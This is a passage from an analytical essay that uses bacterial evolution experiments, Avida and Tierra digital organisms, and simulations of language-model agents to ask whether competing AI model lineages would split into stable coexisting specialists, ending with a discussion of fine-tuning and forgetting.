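These numbers can't be combined into a general rate because the researchers used different definitions of a split. Good and colleagues looked for lineages in DNA, while the 12 out of 12 figure is based on differences in colony size, which had appeared in every population by about generation 330.

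Saxer and colleagues also tested the most different colony types from 11 of those 12 populations against each other. The small-colony type generally did better when it started rare. But it both gained when rare and lost when common, as mutual invasibility requires, in only three populations. In the other eight, the types may have balanced at a proportion outside the tested range, or one of them may have been slowly disappearing.

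The counts could also be too low. San Roman and Wagner cite a computer model of *E. coli*'s metabolism in which a strain living on glucose could support a second strain by releasing any one of 58 substances. Experiments have found only two of these, acetate and glycerol. San Roman and Wagner calculated that the metabolic changes these two require are not unusually small. Other pairs may have evolved unnoticed, because researchers usually found such strains by the look of their colonies.

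Similar opportunities can lead to different amounts of diversity. Kassen, Llewellyn and Rainey (2004) note in *Ecological constraints on diversification in a model adaptive radiation* that the number of new types varies widely between replicate radiations. They relate this variation to the supply of energy and how often the environment is disturbed.

### Radiations on islands and in lakes

Natural radiations have produced far more types than these experiments. Lake Victoria in East Africa has had about 500 species of cichlid fish, most of which probably evolved within the last 15,000 years. If a generation takes a year or two, that is around 10,000 generations, many fewer than Lenski's bacteria have had, so the number of generations alone can't explain the difference. A large lake has many more kinds of food and habitat than a flask of sugar water, and female cichlids help keep species apart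 by choosing males of particular colours.

Mate choice can also fail as a barrier to interbreeding. In *Cichlid fish diversity threatened by eutrophication that curbs sexual selection*, Seehausen, van Alphen and Witte (1997) linked a loss of cichlid diversity to pollution that had clouded the water. Where females could no longer see the males' colours well, closely related species interbred and began to merge. Likewise, if two AI specialists stay separate only because merging them works badly, a better merging method could bring them together even though the markets for both still exist.

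Darwin's finches show how isolation can contribute to a split. More than a dozen species on the Galápagos Islands descend from one ancestral species that arrived within the last few million years. On the usual account, populations on different islands evolved apart, and by the time some of them met again, they were separate species that seldom interbred. Bacteria and AI models copy themselves without mating, so they don't need such a period of separation to split.

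One relative of these finches reached Cocos Island, several hundred kilometres from the Galápagos, and remained a single species there. But Werner and Sherry (1987), in *Behavioral feeding specialization in Pinaroloxias inornata*, found that individual birds specialised in different ways of feeding, which they probably learned from one another. One species thus filled several niches through behaviour, much as a single base model would if it took on different roles through prompts.

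The Cocos finch is less famous than its Galápagos relatives, and radiations that failed or never started generally get less attention. Wagner, Harmon and Seehausen (2012), in *Ecological opportunity and sexual selection together predict adaptive radiation*, corrected for this by comparing cichlid lineages across 46 African lakes, including the majority that had never radiated. Radiation was more likely in deep lakes, in lakes where the fish had had more time, and in lineages whose males and females differed in colour. Researchers studying only Lake Victoria could not have found these patterns, because they would have had no failed radiations for comparison.

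Laboratory work has the same bias in a milder form. Rainey and Travisano chose *P. fluorescens* partly because it quickly produces many kinds of mutants in new conditions. Herron and Doebeli sequenced clearly FS or SS strains from populations that had already split, so their results show how a split proceeds but not how likely one is. An unbiased estimate for AI would need a list of lineages that had each taken over a whole market, including those that stayed uniform. No such list exists, because no base model has yet displaced all its rivals.

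## Experiment: what follows when one of the coexisting types disappears

When biologists remove one of two coexisting types of bacteria, the survivor is in roughly the position of a base model without rivals. It has the whole environment to itself, including the food the other type used to eat. In experiments with *E. coli*, survivors have stayed as they were, evolved towards a form between the two types, or split again.

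### Growing S without L

In *Rediversification Following Ecotype Isolation Reveals Hidden Adaptive Potential* (2023), Ascensao, Denk and colleagues separated the S and L types from Lenski's experiment. The two had coexisted because L grew faster on glucose and S made better use of the acetate L released. The researchers took an S clone from generation 6,500, soon after the split, and grew it without L in 12 cultures, with the usual glucose medium and daily transfers. After nine days, or about 60 generations, two of the cultures contained large colonies as well as small ones. DNA tests ruled out contamination, and the large colonies bred true for about 30 more generations. They named the new type $S_B$, for "big", because they did not want to assume that L had come back.

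They repeated the experiment with S clones from generations 17,000 and 40,000, using 24 cultures of each, and saw no large colonies in the same time. If all 60 cultures had been equally likely to produce $S_B$, the chance of both successes falling among the original 12 would have been about 4 percent. The later clones were therefore probably less likely to produce it, but two successes are too few to tell how much less.

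In a rich broth, by contrast, large colonies appeared within one to three days in nearly every culture, whatever the age of the clone, so the later clones could still produce $S_B$. But $S_B$ outgrows S in that broth and would have spread there even if L had never existed, so its rise is not evidence that it was filling L's empty niche. Adding glucose and pyruvate to the broth kept $S_B$ from appearing. In the medium where S and L evolved, the new type appeared in only two of 60 cultures, although Ascensao and colleagues write that the communities "consistently rediversified".

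The researchers also tested whether $S_B$ can coexist with S in the glucose medium. They mixed the two types so that $S_B$ made up about 1 percent or 99 percent of the culture. Every $S_B$ clone did better against S when it was rare than when it was common. Many gained when rare and lost when common, so they passed the test of mutual invasibility. A few did not clearly gain even when rare, so they may be unable to coexist with S, or may settle at a share of 1 percent or less.

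$S_B$ usually did better when rare against L as well. If it could live with either type, it should have had many chances to appear in Lenski's population, where S and L had been together for tens of thousands of generations. To find out why it hadn't appeared, Ascensao and colleagues added about 1 percent $S_B$ to a mix of S and L near their usual balance, and it generally declined. Two established AI specialists could likewise keep out a third that would do well alongside either one, and nobody would learn that the third was possible until one of the two disappeared.

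#### A different kind of partner

$S_B$ did not simply take over L's way of life. The researchers counted cells roughly every hour for eight hours and again at the end of the day. For the clones from generation 6,500, they found the following:

| Part of the test | L with S | $S_B$ with S |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the day | L starts about two hours late | $S_B$ starts slightly late |
| Growth on glucose | L is clearly faster | The two are nearly equal |
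| After the glucose runs out | S does better | $S_B$ does better |
| Growth on added acetate | S does better | S usually does better, but by less |

The new type had its main advantage later in the day, when S used to be the stronger of the two. In the pair from generation 40,000, the roles were closer to the original ones, with $S_B$ doing better on glucose and S afterwards.

Huang and colleagues cite this experiment in support of their view that two linked trade-offs allow S and L to coexist. They suggest that evolution can quickly adjust a cell's growth rate by changing how the cell regulates its genes, which would explain how a partner could return within days. The late start of $S_B$ fits their account, but its advantage after the glucose runs out fits less well, because under their trade-offs the partner of S would grow fast and do badly at that stage. The experiment is therefore better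 evidence that some second type can return than that the same type does.

The genetic cause of $S_B$ is unknown. Ascensao and colleagues sequenced several $S_B$ clones and found no mutation or mutated gene that consistently distinguished them from S. Either many different mutations can produce the type, or cells inherit the change through something other than their DNA sequence. The gene activity of $S_B$ was much closer to that of S than to that of L. An AI model with quite different weights might also fill a role that a lost model once had, so anyone checking whether a lost type had returned would have to examine the models' behavior.

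### A survivor that moves towards the middle

Removing a competitor can also make the remaining type less specialised. Tyerman, Bertrand and colleagues (2008), in *Experimental demonstration of ecological character displacement*, started with ten populations of *E. coli* that had each split into slow and fast switchers during 1,000 generations on glucose and acetate. From three of these populations they took 20 clones of each type and grew every clone in its own culture for 30 days, or about 200 generations. They compared the cultures on ten features of daily growth, including the pause between finishing the glucose and starting on the acetate. In one of the populations, this pause was nearly five times as long for slow switchers as for fast ones.

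In all three populations, the types became more alike once they lived apart. In two, each type moved towards the other. In the third, both changed in the same direction, but the slow switchers changed more, which narrowed the gap.

The two-market example from the theory of branching suggests a reason. Suppose all the coding specialists disappear and leave only drafting specialists with trait value 0.1. If $s=2$, so that the trade-off favours specialists, a variant at 0.2 earns

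$$W_{0.1}(0.2)=\frac12\left[\left(\frac{0.2}{0.1}\right)^2+\left(\frac{0.8}{0.9}\right)^2\right]\approx 2.4$$

times as much as the residents, because hardly anyone is competing for the coding revenue. If $s=0.5$, so that the trade-off favours generalists, the variant still earns 1.18 times as much. The survivors move towards the middle in both cases, but only in the first do they split again when they get there. Convergence alone is therefore no sign that the lost type will return.

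AI developers could skip the intermediate stages by fine-tuning a pure coding model directly. If $s=2$, such a model introduced among those drafters would earn 50 times what they earn.

Tyerman and colleagues then restored the competition by mixing equal parts of two intermediate clones, one descended from a slow switcher and the other from a fast switcher, in ten cultures. After 100 generations the two had diverged again, although only the slow switcher's descendants had changed much. The gap had grown by less than it had shrunk before. The researchers had planned to measure the gap after 200 generations, but by then the fast switcher's descendants had fallen below 0.1 percent in four of the ten cultures.

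Renewed competition can push two similar types apart, but it can also eliminate one of them before they differ enough to coexist. All ten cultures began with the same two clones, so four in ten is not a general estimate of that risk. For AI models, the result does suggest that broadening the surviving specialists after one type disappears is risky. If developers later wanted two specialists again, they would be starting with models that competed for the same work.

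### The citrate users and their lost partners

In the experiments described so far, researchers removed the competitor. In Ara-3, another of Lenski's twelve populations, a type disappeared without intervention after more than 10,000 generations of coexistence.

The medium in Lenski's experiment contains about 13 times as much citrate as glucose by weight, because citrate helps the bacteria take up iron. *E. coli* normally can't eat citrate when oxygen is present. Around generation 31,000, a variant evolved in the Ara-3 population that could eat a little of it, and by generation 33,000 its descendants had become much better at it. The population grew several-fold. The citrate users eliminated much of the population's diversity, but bacteria from one other long-established lineage survived without eating citrate.

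#### How the two types lived together

In *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, Turner, Blount and colleagues (2023) investigated how the non-users survived. The protein that carries citrate into the cell sends out another molecule in exchange, often succinate, fumarate or malate, all of which can serve as food. The researchers found these substances in cultures of citrate users, and the levels were highest while the cells were taking up citrate.

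Non-users from generation 33,000 and earlier could not grow appreciably on any of the three substances within a day, but every non-user clone tested from generation 34,000 onwards could. A non-user clone from generation 34,000 grew 14 percent faster than one from generation 33,000 when citrate users were present, but 6 percent more slowly when they were absent. The non-users had adapted to living alongside citrate users and had become somewhat worse at living on glucose alone.

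One mutation accounts for part of that disadvantage. The ancestor of the whole experiment carried a gene, *dcuS*, that was broken by five extra letters of DNA, and a deletion repaired it in the non-users. When Turner and colleagues put the repaired gene into the ancestor, the bacteria could grow on the three substances, but they grew more slowly on glucose.

The citrate users also evolved to eat the substances they had released, so the two types' diets overlapped more. In most cross-feeding pairs, the producer grows faster by leaving food half-used. Here the citrate users seem to have gained nothing from releasing these substances, and one with a less wasteful way of importing citrate would probably have done better. A niche that depends on such a flaw would be especially insecure in an AI lineage, because developers would presumably remove the flaw if they noticed it.

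#### Replaying the extinction

The non-users vanished between generations 43,500 and 44,000. In *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015) at first suspected that the citrate users had evolved an improvement that drove the non-users out. They could test this because Lenski's group freezes a sample of each population every 500 generations. Even a very useful mutation needs hundreds of generations to spread in the experiment, so if an improved citrate user was responsible, it should already have been common in the last sample before the extinction. Restarting the population from that sample should then usually lead to the same extinction.

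The researchers started 20 new populations from generation 43,500 and another 20 from generation 40,000, and ran each for 500 generations. The non-users survived in all 40. If the non-users had had a 14 percent chance of dying out in each of the 20 populations started from generation 43,500, there would have been a 95 percent chance of at least one extinction. The non-users also survived in a single population restarted from generation 43,000 and run for 2,500 generations, well past the point where the original non-users had died out.

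The researchers then tested whether non-users could return to a population that had lost them. They added a non-user clone from generation 43,000 to citrate-using clones from before and after the extinction. The non-user clone grew from about 3,000 cells per millilitre to about 4 million in a week, and it fell to the same level when it started at about 30 million. The citrate users had therefore not evolved to exclude the non-users.

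Ordinary bad luck can't explain the extinction either. More than 10 million non-users were in the flask at the end of each day, and each had a 1 percent chance of moving to the next flask. The chance that none of them did is less than

$$0.99^{10{,}000{,}000}\approx 10^{-43{,}648}.$$

Turner and colleagues conclude that the cause was probably an unidentified "random catastrophe", such as soap left in a flask or a fault in the purified water. They also mention more complicated explanations. For example, an improved citrate user may have driven out the non-users and then died out itself, but both events would have had to happen within 500 generations.

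Two types can pass the test of mutual invasibility and coexist for more than 10,000 generations, yet one can still be wiped out by an accident unrelated to their competition. A type cannot recover once it is completely gone. The non-users were at greater risk because they were the smaller group. Similarly, a specialized AI model with few users might disappear because the only company running it went bankrupt, even though its customers still wanted it. There could then be fewer types in use than the market could support.

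#### A niche that stayed open

More than 6,000 generations after the extinction, the old non-user clone could still invade the whole population, but it levelled off at about 300,000 cells per millilitre, less than a tenth of its usual density. It had done much better against a single citrate-using clone from the same date, so Turner and colleagues infer that some of the other citrate users had begun to use the vacated niche.

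This was far slower than the appearance of $S_B$ within nine days. One possible reason is that the citrate users already ate some of the same foods as the non-users, so they had less to gain from the non-users' disappearance than S had from the absence of L. To study the extinction's long-term effects, the researchers kept the population restarted from generation 43,000, in which the non-users are still present, as a thirteenth member of Lenski's experiment.

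An AI specialist restored from saved weights could face the same difficulty, because it would not have improved in storage and its niche might have shrunk.

### What a return depends on

The niche has to be empty, or at least poorly used. In an AI market, whether it is depends on how the dominant lineage won. If it displaced its rivals by doing their work better, they left no niche behind. If the rivals failed because they ran out of money or a government banned them, descendants of the winner could specialise in serving their former customers.

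The survivor must also be able to produce the missing type. When Ascensao and colleagues grew L without S, they saw no obvious split. L may be less able to change than S, may need more time or different conditions, or may have split without any visible change in its colonies. Tyerman and Doebeli found the reverse, since only the L-like slow switchers in their populations could split again. A type's role does not seem to determine whether it can diversify.

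The supply of mutations matters too. S and L come from a population that mutates about 100 times as fast as its ancestor, so a population with an ordinary mutation rate might take much longer to produce something like $S_B$. An AI lineage could also run short of variants if the only surviving weights belonged to a narrow specialist, or if only one company had the right to alter them.

A type that returns must then persist. Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, took mutants carrying one or two early beneficial mutations from Lenski's experiment and competed them against the ancestor and one another. In about 75 percent of the competitions, a strain's advantage shrank as it became more common. But the advantage turned into a disadvantage, as coexistence requires, in only a few competitions (at least two).

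Their simplest explanation for the common pattern is that fast growers finish the food sooner when they are in the majority, which leaves less time for their advantage to build up. By this mechanism, a strain that grows 20 percent faster than its competitor loses about a sixth of its daily advantage as it goes from rare to common, but it still outcompetes the other strain. So if a new AI specialist's growth slows as it spreads, that doesn't show it can coexist with the older models, because the growth of a model that is replacing them could slow in the same way.

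The same researchers suggest that coexistence may be fairly easy to start, provided that further adaptation does not wipe it out. Sweeps that could do so are common in Lenski's experiment. *Adaptation, clonal interference, and frequency-dependent interactions in a long-term evolution experiment*, which followed 42 mutations through the first 20,000 generations of another population, reports strong evidence of such sweeps. A researcher writing for the BEACON Center, an evolution research institute at Michigan State University, describes a pair of types in Lenski's experiment that coexisted for only a few thousand generations.

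The competitions between S and $S_B$ lasted three or four days, which was long enough to see which type gained when rare, but far too short to find out whether $S_B$ would survive the next large improvement in S.

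## Experiment: populations of evolving programs and language-model agents

A researcher who evolves computer programs can record every ancestor and switch mutation off, which nobody can do with *E. coli*. But the researcher also decides how the programs are rewarded. The implications of their coexistence for an AI lineage depend on whether a type's rewards fell as it became more common. If they didn't, the theory of branching predicts no lasting split, and something else must explain why any specialists survived.

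### One ancestor and nine resources

Avida is a software platform in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. In *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life*, Adami compares processor time in Avida to the carbon that bacteria feed on, since a program that gets more of it can copy itself sooner. Every program receives a basic amount and earns more by carrying out logical operations on numbers in its surroundings. One hard operation is "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true and takes a skilled human programmer at least 19 lines of Avida's code.

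In the early experiments, the reward for an operation was the same however many programs performed it. Adami proposed tying each operation to a resource that programs use up. In 2004 Chow, Wilke and colleagues, in *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms*, reported experiments with nine operations and nine such resources. They started each population from one simple program that could copy itself but perform none of the nine operations. Each population could hold 3,000 programs, and each new program replaced a random member. All nine resources flowed in at the same steady rate, and the programs shared them without any separation in space.

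The number of types that evolved depended on the rate of supply. Chow (2005), in *Speciation in Digital Organisms*, gives averages for 25 populations at each rate:

| Units of each resource supplied per time step | Average number of types |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 1 |
| 10 | about 3.5 |
| 100 or 1,000 | about 3 |

No population had more than six types. At the lowest supply rates, an operation used more running time than a program gained from its resource. At the highest rates, the programs couldn't use up the resources, so a rare type gained no advantage from using a neglected resource, and the fastest-copying type dominated. Østman and colleagues found a similar decline in diversity when they raised the resource supply to a simulated population of fixed size.

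Chow and colleagues also tested whether a community of six types was stable. They introduced a few programs of each type in turn among the other five. Each type could increase when rare, and the numbers then settled. The community also persisted with mutation switched off. In a published comment, a reviewer of *Evolution of complexity in RNA-like replicator systems* called switching mutation off the usual test, since mutation can keep supplying a type that would otherwise die out, as it does with the duds in Harris's model. According to the published reply, the test can be ambiguous, because switching mutation off in that paper's model would also change how the types interact.

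The counts of types are less reliable than the tests. Chow grouped programs by their distance in the family tree and set the cutoff so that 75 percent of populations with inexhaustible resources counted as a single type. The other 25 percent counted as more than one type, even though nothing in those populations protected a rare type, so the averages in the table may be somewhat too high.

#### Starting from a generalist

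Another experiment in Chow's thesis began with an evolved program that performed all nine operations, which resembles a base model that can already do everything. These populations split too. In one of them, the descendants lost abilities until there were four types, no two of which used the same resource. One type used four resources and the other three used one each.

The generalist split up because a wide range of abilities is hard to maintain in Avida. Every operation takes running time, which delays copying. The code for one operation can also mutate into the code for another, so a lineage often gains one ability by losing another. Chow notes that generalists are hard to evolve in Avida unless the experimenter sets the rewards to favour them.

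Even so, most types in the community of six used several resources, and one used five. Operations that take little computation can be worth performing even when other types perform them too, which is one reason no population reached nine types.

In *Ecology, Spatial Structure, and Selection Pressure Induce Strong Signatures in Phylogenetic Structure*, Moreno, Rodriguez-Papa and Dolson (2024) limited each Avida program to rewards from two tasks, to keep generalists from disrupting specialisation. This was reasonable for studying how ecology shapes family trees. But an experiment with this limit can't show whether specialists would withstand a generalist, and AI models have no such limit.

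### Niches made by other programs

The experimenters supplied all nine niches in Chow's populations, but a niche arose without being designed in Tierra, the earlier platform that inspired Avida. The ecologist Thomas Ray started Tierra around 1990 with a single self-copying program of 80 instructions. Its descendants included parasites of about 45 instructions, which had lost the code for copying and ran a neighbour's copying code instead. The parasites reproduced quickly because they were short, but they could do so only near a host. They did well while hosts were common and badly once they had crowded the hosts out, so they could not replace the hosts completely. Some hosts later evolved resistance.

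An AI service that passes its harder requests to a larger model would be in a similar position, because it could not displace the model it relied on. But the larger model's owner could cut the service off, whereas Ray's hosts could resist only by evolving.

Some Avida experiments also include parasites, which take resources from their hosts. *Forbidden versus permitted interactions* analyses 100 host-parasite networks that evolved in Avida, averaging about 20 hosts and 20 parasites each. The networks record which parasites could infect which hosts, so these averages don't show how many kinds would have lasted.

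By-products can create niches in Avida as well. *A Comparison of the Effects of Random and Selective Mass Extinctions* (Yedid, Stredwick and colleagues, 2012) describes populations that were supplied with only some of their resources. The programs produced the others as by-products. The deepest split in the family tree was usually very old, and only 11 percent of undisturbed populations lost it during the second half of the experiment.

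Yedid and colleagues then cut the supply of resources a hundredfold for 5,000 time steps in some other populations, and in others killed all but 4 of the 3,600 programs at random. At the end, a split from the earliest part of the experiment survived in 27 percent of the populations that had gone through the shortage and in 56 percent of those that had gone through the cull. Fewer early splits survived the shortage because it favoured simple, fast-copying programs that lived on the basic allowance. A shortage of computing power might likewise favour all-purpose AI models that need little of it over specialists. However, an old split doesn't prove that there are two stable types, since most branches in these trees began with nearly identical programs.

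Types that live on by-products can also be fragile even without a shortage. In simulations by Rocabert and colleagues, when coexistence broke down under a continuous food supply, the type living on by-products usually died out. The types in Chow's experiment lasted under a continuous supply, probably because each could use resources that did not depend on the other types.

### A market with twenty language-model agents

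In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) put language models through a similar process. Each population had 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. All the prompts were reworded copies of one original. In each of 25 rounds, every agent worked out the same arithmetic problem, such as the difference between two products of five-digit numbers.

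Each agent began with 1,000 units of money and received 100 for any answer. In one market it paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer, and in the other it paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) of output. An agent that went bankrupt left the population. To replace it, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable agents and had the language model rewrite that agent's prompt. A third group of populations had no money, and the researchers replaced two random agents in each round. The agents never learned the rules or their results.

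The averages over ten runs of each kind were:

| | Tokens priced | Accuracy priced | No selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the last round | 10% | 94% | 67% |
| Tokens per answer in the last round | 160 | 443 | 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 1.99 | 0.74 | 2 |
| Founders with surviving descendants | 1.3 | 5.1 | 6.7 |
| Final share of the leading founder's descendants | 93% | 47% | 32% |

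When tokens cost money, one founder's descendants made up the whole final population in eight of the ten runs. Chance replacement alone can't explain this, because the populations without selection replaced agents at almost the same rate and kept descendants of far more founders. The accuracy market replaced far fewer agents, which probably helped more of its lineages survive.

The payment rules gave no advantage to a rare type. An agent that gave correct answers with probability $p$ earned on average

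$$100-500(1-p)=500p-400$$

per round in the accuracy market, so it needed to be right 80 percent of the time to break even. In the token market, an agent that used $T$ tokens earned $100-T$. Neither amount depends on the other agents. If 19 agents gave quick answers, the twentieth earned exactly as much from quick answers as it would have done alone. The agents competed only for places in the population, much as Hardin's depositors compete for shares of a joint account with a limit. A near-takeover is what theory predicts under such rules, so it says little about markets where rivals share limited revenue.

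Separate lineages can also survive without becoming different types. Five founders had surviving descendants in the accuracy market, but selection pushed them all towards prompts that asked for careful, step-by-step work. The token market produced prompts such as "You are a silent calculator".

The experiment did find a trade-off between accuracy and saving tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. Suppose one group of customers spent 1,000 units a round on quick answers and another spent 1,000 on careful ones, with each sum split equally among the agents that gave that kind of answer. With 18 quick agents and two careful ones, each quick agent would get about 56 units and each careful one 500, so the careful ones would multiply. But all the agents in the experiment had the same weights, so an operator could serve both groups with one model by changing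 the prompt.

### Payoffs that depend on the group

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users whose payoffs depended on the other agents. Each user chose one of three language models and asked it for either a selfish or a public-spirited strategy, which the model wrote as a short program. The three models and two attitudes made six types. Users played in groups, tended to copy others who had done better, and occasionally changed model or attitude at random.

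One type still came to dominate in two of the three games when groups had 64 members. The selfish strategies of GPT-5.4 Mini averaged 65 percent of the population in the first game and 80 percent in the second. The payoffs in the first game show why. If $n_c$ of $n$ players contribute to a common fund, everyone receives $2n_c/n$, and each player who doesn't contribute keeps 1 unit as well. Holding back therefore gains a player

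$$1-\frac{2}{n},$$

which is 0.5 in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64, however many others contribute. More contributors make everyone richer, but they don't change which choice pays better in a single round. For types to coexist, a change in the mixture has to change which of them does better.

The second game comes closer to that. Everyone receives 2 units if at least half of the group contributes, so a player gains by contributing when the group would otherwise be one contributor short. In a group of 64, that happens only when exactly 31 of the other 63 contribute, so this incentive does little to protect public-spirited types.

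In the third game, players harvested a shared resource, and no type averaged more than 38 percent of the population in the large groups. This mixture might be stable, or it might have lasted only because random changes of model and attitude kept reintroducing every type. The populations also began with three different models, so the experiment can't show whether the descendants of a single model would split.

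### Learners that divide up the work

Li (2026), in *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations*, argues that competition alone is enough to produce specialists. The learners are simple forecasting programs, not language models. In each trial, eight identical learners face changing conditions that Li calls regimes, such as rising, falling, flat and volatile markets. Each learner picks one of five forecasting methods in every round, and only the learner with the best result learns from that round.

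Each learner also has a set of affinities, one for each regime, which add up to 1. A win raises the winner's affinity for the current regime. Li measures how concentrated a learner's affinities $\alpha_r$ are across $R$ regimes with

$$\mathrm{SI}=1-\frac{H(\alpha)}{\log R},\qquad H(\alpha)=-\sum_r \alpha_r\log\alpha_r .$$

The index is 0 when a learner has equal affinities for all regimes and 1 when its affinity is entirely for one regime. The table gives Li's averages over six sets of real data, including weather and city traffic. The last column converts each average into the affinity a learner would have for its main regime if there were four regimes and its affinities for the other three were equal.

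| Learners | Average score | Affinity for the main regime |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing methods at random | 0.127 | 53% |
| Competing, without a bonus | 0.329 | 70% |
| Competing, with a bonus for the preferred regime | 0.747 | 92% |

The headline score of 0.747 depends on a bonus that multiplies a learner's reward in the regime it already prefers. Competition raised the score by 0.20 above random choice, and the bonus added another 0.42. The bonus directly rewards specialising and accounts for most of the gain over random choice, although Li describes it as only speeding up a process that competition causes.

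#### How much the learning rule builds in

Without the bonus, a learner's affinities don't affect which method it picks or whether it wins. They only record the regimes in which it has won. The score of 0.329 therefore means that each learner's wins were concentrated in some regimes. This happens because a learner that wins early by luck learns something from the win that its rivals don't.

The learners face no trade-off in ability. Each keeps separate beliefs about every regime, so learning about rising markets doesn't make it worse in falling ones. The rule that losers learn nothing substitutes for a trade-off, because it keeps them from catching up. Li acknowledges that softer competition would let learners hedge across regimes. Competing AI developers can retrain a losing model, so no such rule applies to them.

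Li reports that the specialised groups forecast 26.5 percent better than groups that used the single best method everywhere. Li acknowledges that the study lacks a harder comparison, with one learner that switches to the best method for each regime. Such a learner would be the equivalent of a general AI model.

The index also scores each learner separately, so eight learners devoted to the same regime would all score 1 even though they were all one type. Some of the printed scores are also unreliable. In one example, a learner with affinities of 0.82, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.06 is given a score of 0.71, but the formula gives 0.52, as Li's own calculation elsewhere in the paper confirms.

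#### A miscount in the proof

Li's first proposition states that if there are more learners than regimes, two learners with identical affinities can't be in equilibrium, because one of them would gain by moving to a less crowded regime. If $k_r$ learners share a regime of value $V$, each expects $V/k_r$. The proof gives a learner that moves to regime $r'$ a payoff of $V/(k_{r'}-1)$. But its arrival adds a competitor, so the payoff should be $V/(k_{r'}+1)$. If all regimes are equally valuable and moving costs nothing, the move pays only when

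$$k_{r'}+1<k_r .$$

The proposition is false as stated, and Li's own setup of eight learners and four regimes provides a counterexample. With two learners in each regime, each learner expects $V/2$ and would expect $V/3$ if it moved to another regime. No learner gains by moving, so four pairs of identical learners are in equilibrium.

After the correction, a weaker claim still holds: sharing a limited reward spreads learners across regimes. If all eight learners choose the same regime, each expects $V/8$, and the first to leave expects $V$. But Li's learners never die or reproduce, so the experiment can't show whether a type would recover after losing most of its members.

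### Specialists that a router creates

*EVOCHAMBER* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that four to five stable specialists "spontaneously emerge" from a pool of 20 initially identical language-model agents. The agents share the same weights and differ only in their prompts and in the notes they collect from past tasks. For each task, software called a router picks a team of three, led by the agent with the best record on that kind of task.

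Every agent's record starts at 0.5. After each task it becomes 70 percent of the old value plus 30 percent of the latest result, so a success on the first task raises it to 0.65 and a complete failure lowers it to 0.35. If the first team succeeds, its three members have the best records, and one of them leads the next task of that kind and gains more experience. In each of three runs, a different agent became the main specialist in the hardest standard mathematics problems, which suggests that early luck decides who specialises.

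Zhang and colleagues write that agents diverge "only because team selection routes them to different task histories". The router therefore creates the specialists. Other rules maintain them:

- If no agent is good at a new kind of task, the system creates one for it.
- If two agents have almost the same record across tasks, the system merges them.
- If an agent stays well below the average for ten tasks in a row, the system deletes it.

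These rules imitate the filling of empty niches and the exclusion of close competitors, but they were designed to. Leadership was also only mildly concentrated. On an index from 0 (all agents lead equally often) to 1 (one agent always leads), it averaged 0.123 over three runs.

The agents also depended on one another's help. After a failure or disagreement, the system passed lessons from the team to agents that were weak at that kind of task. Without this exchange, accuracy on a mixed set of tasks fell from 87 to 76 percent. In a smaller test on 30 mathematics problems, a pool without the exchange did no better than a single agent. Specialists in such a pool are like departments of one company, and they last as long as the operator keeps the rules that separate them.

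### Did being common lower a type's payoff?

| Experiment | Did a type earn less as it became common? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Chow and colleagues, moderate supply | Yes, because it used up its resources | Up to six types, which could grow from rarity |
| Chow and colleagues, highest supply | Hardly, because resources were superabundant | One dominant type |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | No | One founder's descendants at 93% or 47% |
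| Willis and colleagues, groups of 64 | Payoffs varied with the mixture, but rarity gave little protection | One type at 65% or 80% in two of three games |
| Li | Yes, because each round had only one winner | Learners concentrated on particular regimes |
| Zhang and colleagues | No market: a router assigned the work | Four to five specialists |

The comparison within Avida is the most informative because only the supply of resources changed, while the programs, operations and mutation rate stayed the same. Coexistence disappeared when resources were no longer scarce. The contrast between Pilgrim and colleagues' agents and Li's learners is weaker evidence because those two experiments also differ in almost everything else.

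None of the experiments with language-model agents combined shared revenue, replacement of unsuccessful agents and a test of whether a rare type recovers. Pilgrim and colleagues' market could combine all three with a few changes. Customers who want quick answers and customers who want accurate ones would each, as a group, have a fixed budget for the agents to share. Once both types were established, the researchers would remove most agents of one type and see whether its share recovered, first with mutation and then without it. They would also have to introduce an agent that could switch between the two prompts. If that agent took over, a lasting split would have to come from differences in the weights that a new prompt can't reproduce.

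## Experiment: what a fine-tuned specialist loses and whether the split can be undone

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it can create differences that a prompt can't copy. But specialists last only if skills trade off against each other. When fine-tuning makes a model worse at other work, AI researchers call the loss forgetting. They measure it by giving the model the same unrelated tests before and after fine-tuning.

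Forgetting alone doesn't prove a trade-off. A trade-off limits what even the best model can do, but a specialist may have lost a skill only because its developer trained it carelessly. A more carefully trained model could then have both skills and displace the specialist.

### Why training on one task damages another

A neural network has no separate compartments for coding and legal drafting. Many of its weights contribute to both, and fine-tuning on code adjusts them to reduce errors on code. If $L_{\text{code}}$ and $L_{\text{draft}}$ are the errors on the two tasks and $\eta$ is the size of a training step, one step on code changes the drafting error by about

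$$\Delta L_{\text{draft}}\approx-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{draft}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{code}}.$$

Each gradient $\nabla L$ is the direction of weight change that increases that error fastest. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on code improves drafting too. If they point in opposite directions, drafting gets worse, and nothing corrects this because the training data contains no drafting.

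Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested several predictors of how much a model forgets when it is fine-tuned. The best was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from those of the base model, calculated as the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network and 71 percent in language models. How far the weights had moved was a poor predictor of forgetting.

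### What specialists lose in practice

Specialists that people use score much lower than their parents on general skills. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 specialists with their parents. Sixteen were popular mathematics and coding models from Hugging Face, and the researchers trained the other three to estimate the nutritional content of meals. The mathematics models solved 56 percent of competition problems, compared with 11 percent for their parents, but scores on general skills fell by an average of 33.2 points across the specialists. The nutrition models had learned from English examples, and the share of their replies that matched the user's language fell from 77 to 2 percent.

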